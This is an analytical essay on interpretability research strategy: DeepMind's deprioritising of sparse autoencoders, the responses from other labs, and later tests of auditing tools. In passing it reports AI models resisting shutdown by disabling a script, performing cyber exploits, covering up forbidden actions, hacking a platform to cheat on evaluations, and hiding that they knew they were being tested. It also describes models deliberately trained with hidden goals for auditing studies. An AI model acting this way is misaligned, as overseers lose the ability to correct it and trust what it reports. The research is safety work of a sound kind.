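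The team's time horizon also mattered. The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and it thinks AGI is likely enough to arrive in two to five years that it favours work that would be useful by then. Someone confident that AGI is decades away has less reason to hurry, though Google DeepMind thinks frequent feedback would still speed up their research. Some critics replied that this kind of reasoning steers people away from deep discoveries.

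The team called ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several." Its recommendation was for the marginal researcher, the next person deciding what to work on, and it did not tell everyone to leave. In the same post, it explained the decision about SAEs in a similar way, saying they were useful but did not seem useful enough to justify how much the field was investing in them.

### Splitting eight researchers

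An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Eight researchers can divide their time between an old agenda and a new one. Each agenda has diminishing returns, because people do the most promising projects first. Let the value of an agenda grow with the square root of the number of people on it, so that four times as many people produce twice the value. If x people work on the old agenda, the total value per year is

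$$V(x) = a\sqrt{x} + b\sqrt{8-x}$$

Here a is what one person working alone would produce on the old agenda, and b is the same for the new one. At the best split, shifting a little more time in either direction gains nothing, so the last bit of effort must be worth the same on both sides:

$$\frac{a}{2\sqrt{x}} = \frac{b}{2\sqrt{8-x}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{x}{8-x} = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^2$$

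Suppose b is 15. While the old agenda looks like a breakthrough, a is 30, and x/(8 − x) is 4, so 6.4 of the eight people should work on it. After a series of poor results, the team lowers a to 10, and the best number of people falls to 2.5. If a falls to 3, the best number is 0.3, or about a day and a half a week for one person.

Because the ratio is squared, the ratio of people on the two agendas should change by a larger factor than the team's estimate of a. When a drops by two-thirds, the old agenda goes from four times as many people as the new one to fewer than half as many. A team that lowered its estimate of a to 10 but left 6.4 people on the old agenda would produce 44 units of value a year instead of a possible 51.

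The best split depends only on the ratio of a to b. If a stays at 30 and b rises from 15 to 45, the best number on the old agenda also falls to 2.5. A large move therefore doesn't show that a team has lost faith in its old agenda, since a better opportunity may have appeared. When considering whether to go back, a team that left because a fell should watch for progress on the old agenda. If it left because b rose, that progress may not be enough, and it should also check whether the new opportunities have held up. Google DeepMind gives both reasons for its move but doesn't say how much of it each one explains.

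### When fifty other people are already working on it

So far, the eight researchers are alone in the world. Now suppose that 50 people elsewhere already work on the old agenda and none on the new one. The value of the old agenda is a√(50 + x), so the team's next person adds much less to it. Sending the first person is worthwhile only if

$$\frac{a}{2\sqrt{50}} > \frac{b}{2\sqrt{8}}, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{a}{b} > \sqrt{\frac{50}{8}} = 2.5$$

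| Value of a (with b = 15) | a/b | Best number on the old agenda, no outsiders | Best number with 50 outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.0 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |

If a is 30, one person working alone would get twice as much from the old agenda as from the new one, but the team should still send nobody to it. The old agenda hasn't become less valuable. Even if a is 10, the 50 outsiders produce about 71 units of value a year. All eight team members together would add only about 5 to that, compared with 42 on the new agenda. So the team can be right to leave even if the outsiders are right that the old agenda is still worth something.

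The same numbers can be used to interpret the suggestion by Smith and colleagues that the field had over-invested. Suppose someone could assign all 58 people. With a at 30, the best plan would have 46 of them on the old agenda, close to the 50 already there. With a at 10, it would have only 18. Having 50 people on the agenda was therefore sensible while people hoped for a breakthrough, but is far too many once that hope fades, even though 18 should still stay.

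| People on old and new agenda (a = 10, b = 15) | Value of the old | Value of the new | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 8 | 71 | 42 | 113 |
| 18 and 40 | 42 | 95 | 137 |
| 0 and 58 | 0 | 114 | 114 |

The bottom row shows a risk of public advice. If everyone leaves the old agenda because a respected team left, the field ends up barely better off than when too many people were working on it. This is a real possibility with SAEs, since about 50 people have trained under Nanda through MATS alone, and many more read the team's posts. Smith and colleagues reduced the risk by writing that others should keep working on SAEs, but a headline about DeepMind dropping the method reaches more people than that qualification does.

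The result depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that nobody else works on the new agenda. If 50 outsiders also worked on it, the value of a/b above which the team should send its first person to the old agenda would fall from 2.5 to 0.93. The number of people working on the alternatives therefore matters as much as the number working on SAEs. Google DeepMind argues that task-driven work is comparatively neglected, which supports leaving SAEs, but doesn't say how many people do it.

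The example also treats the team's work as interchangeable with everyone else's. An industrial lab can train SAEs at a scale most academic groups can't afford, so its contribution to the agenda may be quite different from that of a fifty-first academic. If outsiders depend on tools that only a few companies can build, the team may do more for the old agenda by building those tools than by doing research with them.

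### Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025, nine months after the team deprioritised SAE research, Google DeepMind announced *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a set of SAEs and transcoders for every layer of all five sizes of its Gemma 3 models, including the chat-tuned versions. It also released crosscoders that span four layers of each model and, for the two smallest models, transcoders that span all layers. Google DeepMind believed that this was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory. Producing it required storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first Gemma Scope, and training more than a trillion parameters in total.

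The staffing suggests that the team had moved away from SAEs much more than these figures indicate. The technical paper *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) credits Callum McDougall with leading the bulk of the project. McDougall also wrote the visualisations and ran the automated interpretability tests. Most of the other contributions listed are advice, supporting work or things that already existed, such as the training code and the SAE design from the first release. A team can evidently move people and compute by very different amounts. An agenda that occupied most of a team in 2024 could, by 2025, take up mainly one person's time and still use a great deal of hardware.

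In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team repeated that it had deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs and hoped that the release would be useful to others. McDougall and colleagues wrote that they were "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures" and more interested in debugging strange behaviour and tracing computations across many layers. They made the release because of a recent surge of work using SAEs for such purposes. The open problems they listed included finding practical tasks on which to compare SAEs with simple baselines, the same kind of test that had led the team to deprioritise SAE research.

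The release also applied several lessons from the March post. The team made the chat versions by further training finished SAEs for the untuned models on real replies, as Smith and colleagues had recommended. It used a form of Matryoshka training to reduce absorption, and added a penalty that removed every latent active on more than a tenth of tokens. The penalty is questionable, because Sun and colleagues had found that many such latents reflect something real in the model.

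Even so, using the tool and researching it overlapped somewhat, because the release required new research on how to train dictionaries. A tool that covers several layers has connections between every pair of them, so the computation it needs would normally grow with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues got it to grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead. They also found a new way to start training from finished single-layer SAEs. Joining these SAEs together produced many duplicates, since neighbouring layers often represent the same concept, so whenever they chose a latent from an early layer, they excluded the most similar ones in later layers.

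Under the invented numbers, keeping one person on tools could make sense even for a team that had otherwise left. With a at 10 and 50 outsiders, one more ordinary researcher adds about 0.7 units of value to the old agenda, while the new agenda loses about 2.7 without that person. But if the person builds a tool that makes all 50 outsiders 5% more productive, the gain is about 3.5. The tool is worth building if it improves their work by 4% or more. This calculation assumes that outsiders actually use the tool, and it leaves out computing power, which would have other uses inside a company. The case for building tools also weakens as people leave the field, so a team that persuades others to drop SAEs makes its own SAE release less valuable.

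### What moving costs

The square-root formula sets no minimum group size, so it overvalues tiny groups. When a is 3, it gives 0.3 people, which isn't practical, since someone who spends a day and a half a week on SAEs will struggle even to keep up with the literature. Suppose a group needs at least three people to achieve anything. With no outsiders and a at 10, this barely matters, because three people is already close to the best number. But once a falls below about 5, the team does better to leave altogether than to keep three people on, so a small change of opinion can cut its staffing from three to zero in one step.

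Moving also makes people less productive for a time. A 2025 study in *Nature* measured how far researchers' new work departs from their earlier work and found a "pivot penalty", meaning that the further they move, the less impact the new work has. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), written for The Unjournal, a reviewer of an earlier version praised its data and broad applicability but thought that fields might have been a better basis for comparing work than journals. The reviewer also said that recognition may come later for a new line of work than for an established one, so part of the penalty could be a delay, and thought that the study had not looked closely enough at the benefits of pivoting.

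Suppose this penalty cuts what the team gets from the new agenda by 30%, so that b in the example falls from 15 to 10.5. With a at 10 and no outsiders, the best number on the old agenda rises from 2.5 to 3.8. If the penalty fades as people learn, the number falls back towards 2.5, so a team that expects this should move in stages. The study is of little help in choosing the right figure for DeepMind, because the team went from studying the insides of language models with SAEs to studying them with other tools, which is a short move by the standards of science as a whole. Google DeepMind reports that its researchers' skills carried over well, though it was defending its own decision.

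Much of what a team knows about training SAEs, such as which settings fail and which odd results are harmless, is never written down, so it is lost when people leave. Work on Gemma Scope 2 kept some of this knowledge in use and produced working code and finished SAEs that a later team could start from.

Unlike staff costs, the cost of training SAEs is fixed, and a team without outside help has to pay it before getting any value from the agenda. The cost of the first Gemma Scope was already sunk, but every new family of models needs new SAEs, and McDougall and colleagues still describe a full set as costly compared with probes or steering vectors. In the example without outsiders, keeping the best number of people on the old agenda is worth 8.6 units a year more than leaving when a is 10, but only 0.8 more when a is 3. A training cost equivalent to 5 units is therefore worth paying in the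 first case but not in the second. The cheaper SAEs that Smith and colleagues hoped for would lower the value of a needed to justify staying. A public release lowers it further, since anyone who can use the finished SAEs avoids most of the training cost.

The last omission is the value of being able to return to the old agenda. Suppose that a has fallen to 3, but that there is a 10% chance each year of a discovery that raises it to 30. After such a discovery, a team able to return at once would produce 95 units a year, compared with 42 if it stayed away. The chance of that gain is worth about 5 units a year, while keeping two people on the old agenda lowers output by about 1.4 units a year. So if the team would otherwise lose the ability to return, it should keep them there, even though their research alone doesn't justify it. If it could rebuild the group within a few months, keeping them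 for this purpose is worth much less.

Outsiders change this calculation too. If 50 other people stay on the old agenda, *a* would have to rise above 37.5 before the team should send anyone back. A discovery that raised it only to 30 would not be enough, because the others would already be doing most of the valuable work. This makes the first of DeepMind's two conditions, a particularly important and tractable direction, easier to justify than the second, general progress on SAEs. A neglected problem within SAE research is in effect a small agenda of its own, and the team could be among the first to work on it. General progress would make the whole field more attractive, but it would also attract other researchers.

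## How other researchers and laboratories responded

### Praise for the candour, and a charge of lateness

Smith and colleagues published their results on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read, and readers mostly received them warmly. In the discussion where Marks disputed what the harmful-intent experiment had tested, one of the forum's curators chose the post for wider readership. The curator liked that the team had reported negative results and explained how these changed its plans, and thought the team had changed its mind by about the right amount.

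Another commenter had worked with others in the MATS programme in 2023 to compare simple ways of finding a concept's direction in activations. Linear probes classified well, but their directions didn't work for steering. Subtracting the average activations of one class from those of the other worked well for both. The results appeared only as a figure in a longer paper, and the commenter thought in hindsight that they should perhaps have been a separate paper. The comparison didn't include SAEs, which researchers were only starting to apply to language models. So before most of the spending on SAEs, there was already evidence that simple baselines were strong, but few people would have seen it.

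Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, was more critical. When DeepMind's team announced its wider change of strategy in December 2025, Hendrycks thanked Nanda for writing about it, since most people change direction quietly, but called the outcome entirely foreseeable. Hendrycks had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 list of research priorities. He thought the approach stayed dominant for years because the field deferred too much to admired researchers, above all Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah.

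The reasons behind this view were already public. In May, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) had argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* against trying to explain networks by working out what their parts do. The newsletter version of their article opens with a report that DeepMind was deprioritising "mechanistic interpretability", which is the whole field. The version on the AI Frontiers website instead has "sparse autoencoders", the one method the team had announced in March that it was deprioritising.

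Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that a large model's reasoning may be too complex for a short explanation. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and drivers often can't explain why they chose one parking space over another, because too many small influences went into the choice. They also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind is unlikely to capture a model's behaviour. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up a kilobyte, at least a billion times less. If so short a description were enough, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model. A summary also tends to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

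These arguments are fairly strong against the complete inventory that some researchers wanted from SAEs, but weaker against narrower uses. For example, an investigator who wants to know why a model disabled a safeguard needs to explain only one decision, and that explanation can be short even if the whole model has no short description.

The article also reviews a decade of methods that looked good at first. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's decision, but in 2020 researchers found that the maps barely changed when they set some of the network's layers to random values. In 2021, others found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when they tried a different dataset. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding components that helped the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla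 with one task, but those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott add SAEs to this list, call the returns "roughly nonexistent", and recommend planning as if mechanistic interpretability will not work out.

Some interpretability research has produced practical benefits. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* cites Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2013 used an interpretability method to find a record-setting image classifier. It also cites induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns, whose discovery led to better designs for other models. These advances improved the models' performance rather than their safety, so they address only part of the complaint.

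Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start from patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering that Hendrycks has worked on. DeepMind's experiment fits this view well, because the linear probe that beat the SAEs reads such a pattern. But the claim to have foreseen the outcome deserves some caution. Someone who expected nothing useful from mechanistic interpretability would have predicted the probing results but missed the value of SAEs for discovery, where they helped researchers extract a hidden goal from a model.

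### The worry about deep discoveries

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at DeepMind and OpenAI, had almost the opposite complaint. He objected to choosing projects, as the December strategy did, by their expected impact, the team's comparative advantage and the prospect of benefits within ten years. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them, and that a scientist who worked only on plans with foreseeable benefits would probably never have started on such theories.

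Ngo wanted more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and feared that practical projects would drift towards politics. For example, work on stopping models from behaving differently during tests could help developers fix a model, or it could end up mainly producing evidence to convince politicians and company leaders. Ngo added that interpretability was not the main target of this criticism, and called mechanistic interpretability one of only two areas of safety research that seemed robustly good.

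Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from engineering-style work, in which he included a lot of academic science, so anyone who thinks such work can make AI substantially safer should usually prefer it. Shah thought he and Ngo really disagreed about whether it can, a question that no experiment on SAEs would settle. Ngo doubted that such work could be relied on and thought some of it might do harm.

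Google DeepMind's team had anticipated the objection and accepts part of it. Its members disagree about how much undirected research there should be, but they agree that some of the field should do it. They think such research already gets more than its share because many researchers enjoy it most. In their own exploratory projects, they aim to find out within two weeks whether a direction shows promise. They think a project that reaches its deadline without a task to validate its findings should get at most one extension.

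Neither side has much data. Newton and Darwin were picked in hindsight because they succeeded, so their cases don't show how many curious people found nothing. The claim that curiosity-driven work is over-represented is also only an impression. The SAE case doesn't help much either, because SAE research had practical goals from the start and wasn't driven by curiosity alone. The team's error was to go so long without checking whether it was getting closer to those goals. Ngo could accept that criticism completely and still want more basic science.

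*What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* asks what practical interpretability is ultimately for. It points out that a full understanding of models might one day support guarantees, such as that a model is honestly reporting its beliefs, while practical work seemed to offer nothing as important. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* gives a possible answer. It argues that interpretability has too many deep problems to support very confident conclusions, but is still worth having as one safeguard among several. Even if it did nothing for superintelligence, it argues, helping with the powerful systems that come before would justify the investment. If so, a team that gives up on guarantees loses less than the questioner feared, since it was unlikely to get them.

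Another critic argued in 2026 that DeepMind's way of measuring progress would gradually shift interpretability research away from understanding models. Looking inside a model requires access and special tools that aren't needed for simpler methods such as rewording a prompt. If interpretability projects continue only when they beat these simpler methods on some metric, the critic argued, the remaining projects will be those that improve metrics, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works.

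The critic's example was the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model turns a list of activations into a written explanation, and a second tries to rebuild the activations from the text. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding them accurately. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and it revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. However, nobody can trace a part of the explanation to a part of the activations, and the first model may describe things that aren't there. The critic therefore thought the method might fail both as a way to understand models and as a safety tool.

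That seems too harsh in this case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported their audit findings with independent methods, and automated investigators that had the tool outperformed baselines at auditing a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. One of the lead authors was Kantamneni, who had earlier shown how easily SAEs can look better than they are when compared with weak baselines.

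Google DeepMind holds that a task can itself test understanding, for instance by asking researchers to predict which change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. In one of the team's investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was solving maths problems, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown had priority, the model always allowed it.

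The team gained real understanding this way without looking at any activations, but the approach worked only because the model had written down what it was thinking.

### Anthropic's priorities from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic knew much of the same evidence about SAEs that DeepMind had, but it did not follow DeepMind in shifting research away from them in 2025. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), published in January 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team had planned its next few months partly around its results with dictionary learning. The team had already applied the method to models with billions of parameters and found latents that responded to the same concept in many languages.

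Even then, the team had doubts. It found readable latents in small networks that recognise handwritten digits, but couldn't tell whether they were the networks' own features or just clusters of similar images. If there were a fixed number of true features, the reconstruction error should fall quickly until the dictionary contained them all and then level off. The team looked for this levelling off and didn't find it. It left open whether features were "just a pragmatically useful abstraction", which is close to the comparison with clustering that Rajamanoharan made more than a year later.

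Anthropic had already deprioritised another approach, training models to use only a few neurons at a time so that they would be understandable from the start. Thought experiments and small trials were enough to turn up counterexamples, without a large failed project. In one trial, a single neuron responded to three unrelated kinds of text, and the model distinguished them by combining the neuron's activation with information stored elsewhere. Enforcing sparsity had moved the mixing of concepts to a part of the model where it was harder to study.

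Another idea in the same update, transcoders, was more successful. Transcoders make it easier to follow a computation from one step to the next, and the team was experimenting with early versions of them. Anthropic later used transcoders for circuit tracing, in which researchers map how latents activate one another. For example, when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first activates "Texas", then combines "Texas" with "capital" to reach "Austin".

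Anthropic published major circuit-tracing results at almost the same time as DeepMind announced that it was leaving fundamental SAE research. Conmy called the progress exciting but thought many conditions would have to hold before it directly helped safety. Rajamanoharan, in his exchange with Marks, liked the work's emphasis on better tools and its acceptance that researchers may have to adjust the results by hand.

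In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company was "doubling down" on interpretability and aimed to use it to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027. He compared the long-term aim to a brain scan with a high chance of catching tendencies to lie or seek power, and said he would bet strongly on the field getting there within five to ten years. The essay urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability. A month earlier, DeepMind had moved away from sparse autoencoders, the field's most prominent method.

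Amodei's evidence was the circuit-tracing work and an exercise in which several teams, some using interpretability tools, found a flaw that others had deliberately put into a model. He admitted that a gap remained between theory and practical value. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei believed that even a small model may contain a billion or more, which would mean Anthropic had found at most about 3% of Sonnet's features.

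None of this contradicts DeepMind's measurements, because DeepMind had tested what SAEs could do in early 2025, while Amodei was betting on where the whole field would be years later. Amodei also had a commercial interest, since Anthropic hoped that interpretability would give it an advantage over competitors, and the essay was partly a recruitment appeal. Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, years before the brain scan was likely to be ready. Amodei concluded that everyone should invest more in interpretability, but someone else could take the same dates as a reason to concentrate on whatever works now.

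Opinions also differed inside the company. Marks thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, vague and approximate versions of it should already be useful.

On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the interpretability team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team had historically focused on understanding networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now put more effort into research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also continued to do basic science, including new research that describes how models think at different levels of abstraction.

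One of the reasons Lindsey puts first is that models had become better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning. Anthropic found this in Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A safety team that relies on reading a model's reasoning, as DeepMind's did with the shutdown script, will therefore miss more, and the need for monitors that read activations becomes more urgent.

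Claude and other models had also carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and had tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Such incidents have to be investigated, and the explanation often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey's team had put significant effort into these investigations and into explaining them publicly.

These needs would have been just as pressing if SAEs had met every hope, so the shift does not by itself show that SAEs were disappointing. In the earlier example with eight researchers, these needs raise *b*, the value of the new agenda, without changing *a*, the value of the old one. Disappointment may still have played a part, because a team close to a complete decomposition would have had an excellent tool for reading unwritten reasoning and little reason to change course. But the older work could also have been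 going roughly as planned, only too slowly for the problems of 2026.

Anthropic was still working on SAEs. In Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026), members of its fellowship programme presented a new variant and called SAEs "a valuable tool". But some newer methods are much simpler. In the October *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved a technique that reads the concepts in a model's middle layers with a single linear map for each layer. They grouped similar activations and largely discarded the groups that gave poor readings.

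### OpenAI and Goodfire

OpenAI, which had scaled SAEs to GPT-4 in 2024, uses activation probes as the first stage of monitoring its models for misbehaviour when its own staff use them (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026). A model then reviews the activity, an agent investigates, a further automated investigation follows, and finally a human responds. Smith and colleagues had recommended linear probes for much the same job. But a company can use probes to watch for known dangers and SAEs to look for unknown ones, so OpenAI's use of probes doesn't show how much SAE research it still does.

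Goodfire, an interpretability company, also built probes for a known danger: reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to work out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire found a clear signal inside models that accompanies reward hacking, and its probes can detect that signal while the model is running.

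At the same company, Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, questioned the assumption that had made SAEs seem necessary, which is that networks usually mix unrelated concepts in their neurons. If they don't, researchers can study the neurons directly, without a second network to untangle them. Cammarata estimates that in one open model, Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons have one main function when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Many apparent exceptions look like a single function that expanded over time. One neuron first detected the letter pair "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", even though "i" and "y" are never adjacent in that phrase.

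Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as one job. DeepMind's team responded to the trouble with SAEs by lowering its ambitions for understanding networks, while Cammarata gives up the decomposition and thinks the outlook for mechanistic interpretability is better than most people believe. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

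### Disagreement or division of labour

In 2025 the laboratories disagreed about the chances of success. DeepMind's team saw an approximation error that showed no sign of going away, while Amodei thought the field was on the verge of solving the problem. Laboratories can still agree on how to divide the work despite such a disagreement.

Suppose there are two laboratories and a long-term agenda with probability *p* of success. Success is worth 100 if one laboratory pursues the agenda and 120 if both do, because the second mostly repeats the first's work. Near-term safety work is worth 15 if one laboratory does it and 25 if both do. These numbers are invented.

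| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Both on the long-term agenda | 120*p* |
| One on each | 100*p* + 15 |
| Both on near-term work | 25 |

Splitting the work is the best choice for any *p* between 10% and 75%. A laboratory that puts *p* at 15% and another that puts it at 60% should therefore both want to split it, and the more hopeful one is the natural choice for the long-term half. In 2025, Anthropic continued to decompose models while DeepMind turned to practical tasks, which was roughly this split, though the laboratories don't seem to have planned it. Amodei wanted competitors to invest more in interpretability too, although practical work might have satisfied that request.

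If the misbehaving models of 2026 make near-term work three times as valuable, then two laboratories doing it produce 75, and one on each agenda produces 100*p* + 45. Splitting up is now better than both doing near-term work only if *p* is above 30%. A laboratory that put *p* at 20% would have been right to stay with the long-term agenda in 2025 and right to leave it by the end of 2026, even if it had learned nothing new about SAEs. This is probably the fairest way to understand Anthropic's shift, and it fits the reasons Lindsey puts first.

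Ngo's worry carries more weight at the end of 2026 than it did a year earlier, because two of the laboratories that had invested most in reverse-engineering models have turned towards near-term work. They are responding to the same pressures, so neither is likely to return to long-term work to make up for the other's shift. The remaining long-term work is Anthropic's continuing basic science, Cammarata's study of neurons and whatever academic groups can manage, often with SAEs that companies have released.

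## What later work shows about the decision

DeepMind's team based its decision on the evidence available in early 2025, nearly all of which came from tasks where researchers already knew what they were looking for. Over the next 21 months, other groups tested SAEs as discovery tools and developed possible replacements for them.

### Trained SAEs against nearly random ones

The later result that looks worst for SAEs comes from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which tested them on artificial activations under favorable conditions. The researchers built each activation, a list of 100 numbers, from about 20 of 3,200 known features, and gave every SAE exactly 3,200 latents with a target of 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of the three had a close match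 in its dictionary for only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, OpenAI's TopK, found 99.9% of the features.

In real networks, some features are far more common than others. The researchers imitated this in the version of the test described earlier, where three designs found only 7–9% of the features despite explaining most of the variance, and TopK found 43%. Nearly all the features that any design found were common ones. This is a problem for safety work because a mechanism for deception might be active very rarely. The Matryoshka SAE was one of the three designs that found the fewest features, although it had come first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial test, so the ranking of designs seems to depend on how researchers construct the data.

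Nobody knows the true features behind real activations. The researchers therefore asked whether the usual scores can distinguish a trained SAE from one that has been prevented from learning much. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B under three restrictions. One kept the decoder's directions fixed at random values, and another let them move only a limited distance from those values. The third fixed the encoder's weights instead, so that chance largely decided which inputs each latent responded to. The paper's headline figures show little difference:

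| Score | Fully trained SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from latent descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted SAEs were less random than these figures make them sound. The figures for variance and for changing facts come from the mildest restriction, which required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. Such a direction could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a learned feature, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model's activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the restriction left plenty of room to learn. When the researchers fixed the decoder completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the score for changing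 facts fell to about 0.6.

The probing result is harder to dismiss. At one level of sparsity, an SAE with a completely random decoder scored 0.70, the same as the trained one, and an SAE with a random encoder scored 0.65, where guessing would score 0.50. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, a few will match almost any concept by luck. Sparse probing was the most repeatable of the SAEBench scores Chanin audited, but a repeatable score can still be a poor measure of what an SAE has learned.

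The researchers say they are criticizing how the field evaluates SAEs rather than judging SAEs themselves. Their work supports DeepMind's decision to stop trying to improve SAEs as measured by these scores. It is weaker evidence that nobody could have built a good SAE, because TopK found nearly everything in the simpler test.

### The auditing game

The best evidence for SAEs in 2025 came from the auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran on a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden goal. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The researchers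 then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. Three of four human teams won the game by discovering the motive behind the odd behaviour.

DeepMind's team counted this among the successes of SAEs, although semantic search (the search by meaning that Marks had mentioned) also worked well. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers later replaced the human teams with AI agents, which could play the game many times without remembering the answer. A single agent won 13% of the time, often failing because it stuck to an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning.

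But the SAE's usefulness depended on its training data. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents could win when that data included the invented documents, but failed when it didn't. The SAE may have been little more than a complicated way of searching for incriminating text.

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the game again with an SAE trained only on general data. It had latents for individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for what connected them, the idea of exploiting reward models. The SAE did not reliably help the agents win. Agents that could search the early training data often searched for something like "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse, because they assumed the problem had started there and looked there first.

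The game therefore supports using SAEs mainly when an auditor has the incriminating data and can train an SAE on it, but such an auditor could also just search the data. An auditor would have a much better reason to use an SAE if a model had developed a bad goal that no document described. The SAE trained without the documents comes closest to that case, and it did not reveal the goal.

### A larger test of discovery

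One game with one model is weak evidence for or against a method. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*. Their co-authors include Marks, as well as Conmy, who had worked on DeepMind's harmful-intent experiment and was by then at Anthropic. They trained 14 hidden behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, such as secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests and inventing citations about AI safety. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to disclose the behaviour when asked. The combinations produced 56 models.

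An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, which counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tools did not use the model's internals. One of them had a second model write many varied openings for the tested model to continue as plain text, which raised the success rate to 58%. SAEs helped little on any type of model.

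SAEs did help in one case. On one of the models with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in only 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone, but in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE helped because latents for AI governance and criticism of government led the investigator to ask about specific laws. Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case because the tool made a difference, so it doesn't show how often SAEs help. Three other tools did better on the same model, with 14 or 15 successes.

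The SAE tool showed only the latents that were active on 50 generic prompts, so it might have missed behaviours that appear only in special circumstances. The investigator also failed to use some of the clues it had. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE tool showed latents for competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for cheating. A more capable investigator might have succeeded with the same clues.

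Even so, this result counts against the hope that SAEs would be useful for discovery, which DeepMind's experiment had left largely untested. The activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, was one of the tools that beat the SAE on the regulation case. Like the SAE, it read activations from 50 generic prompts, but it succeeded in 14 of 16 runs. The activations evidently contained the information, and the investigator made better use of it as sentences than as a list of latents.

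### Audits of real models

Planted behaviours may be easier or harder to find than those that arise by accident, so audits of real models matter too. The best known is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that audit, according to DeepMind, SAEs were no better than simple steering at suppressing the model's awareness of being tested.

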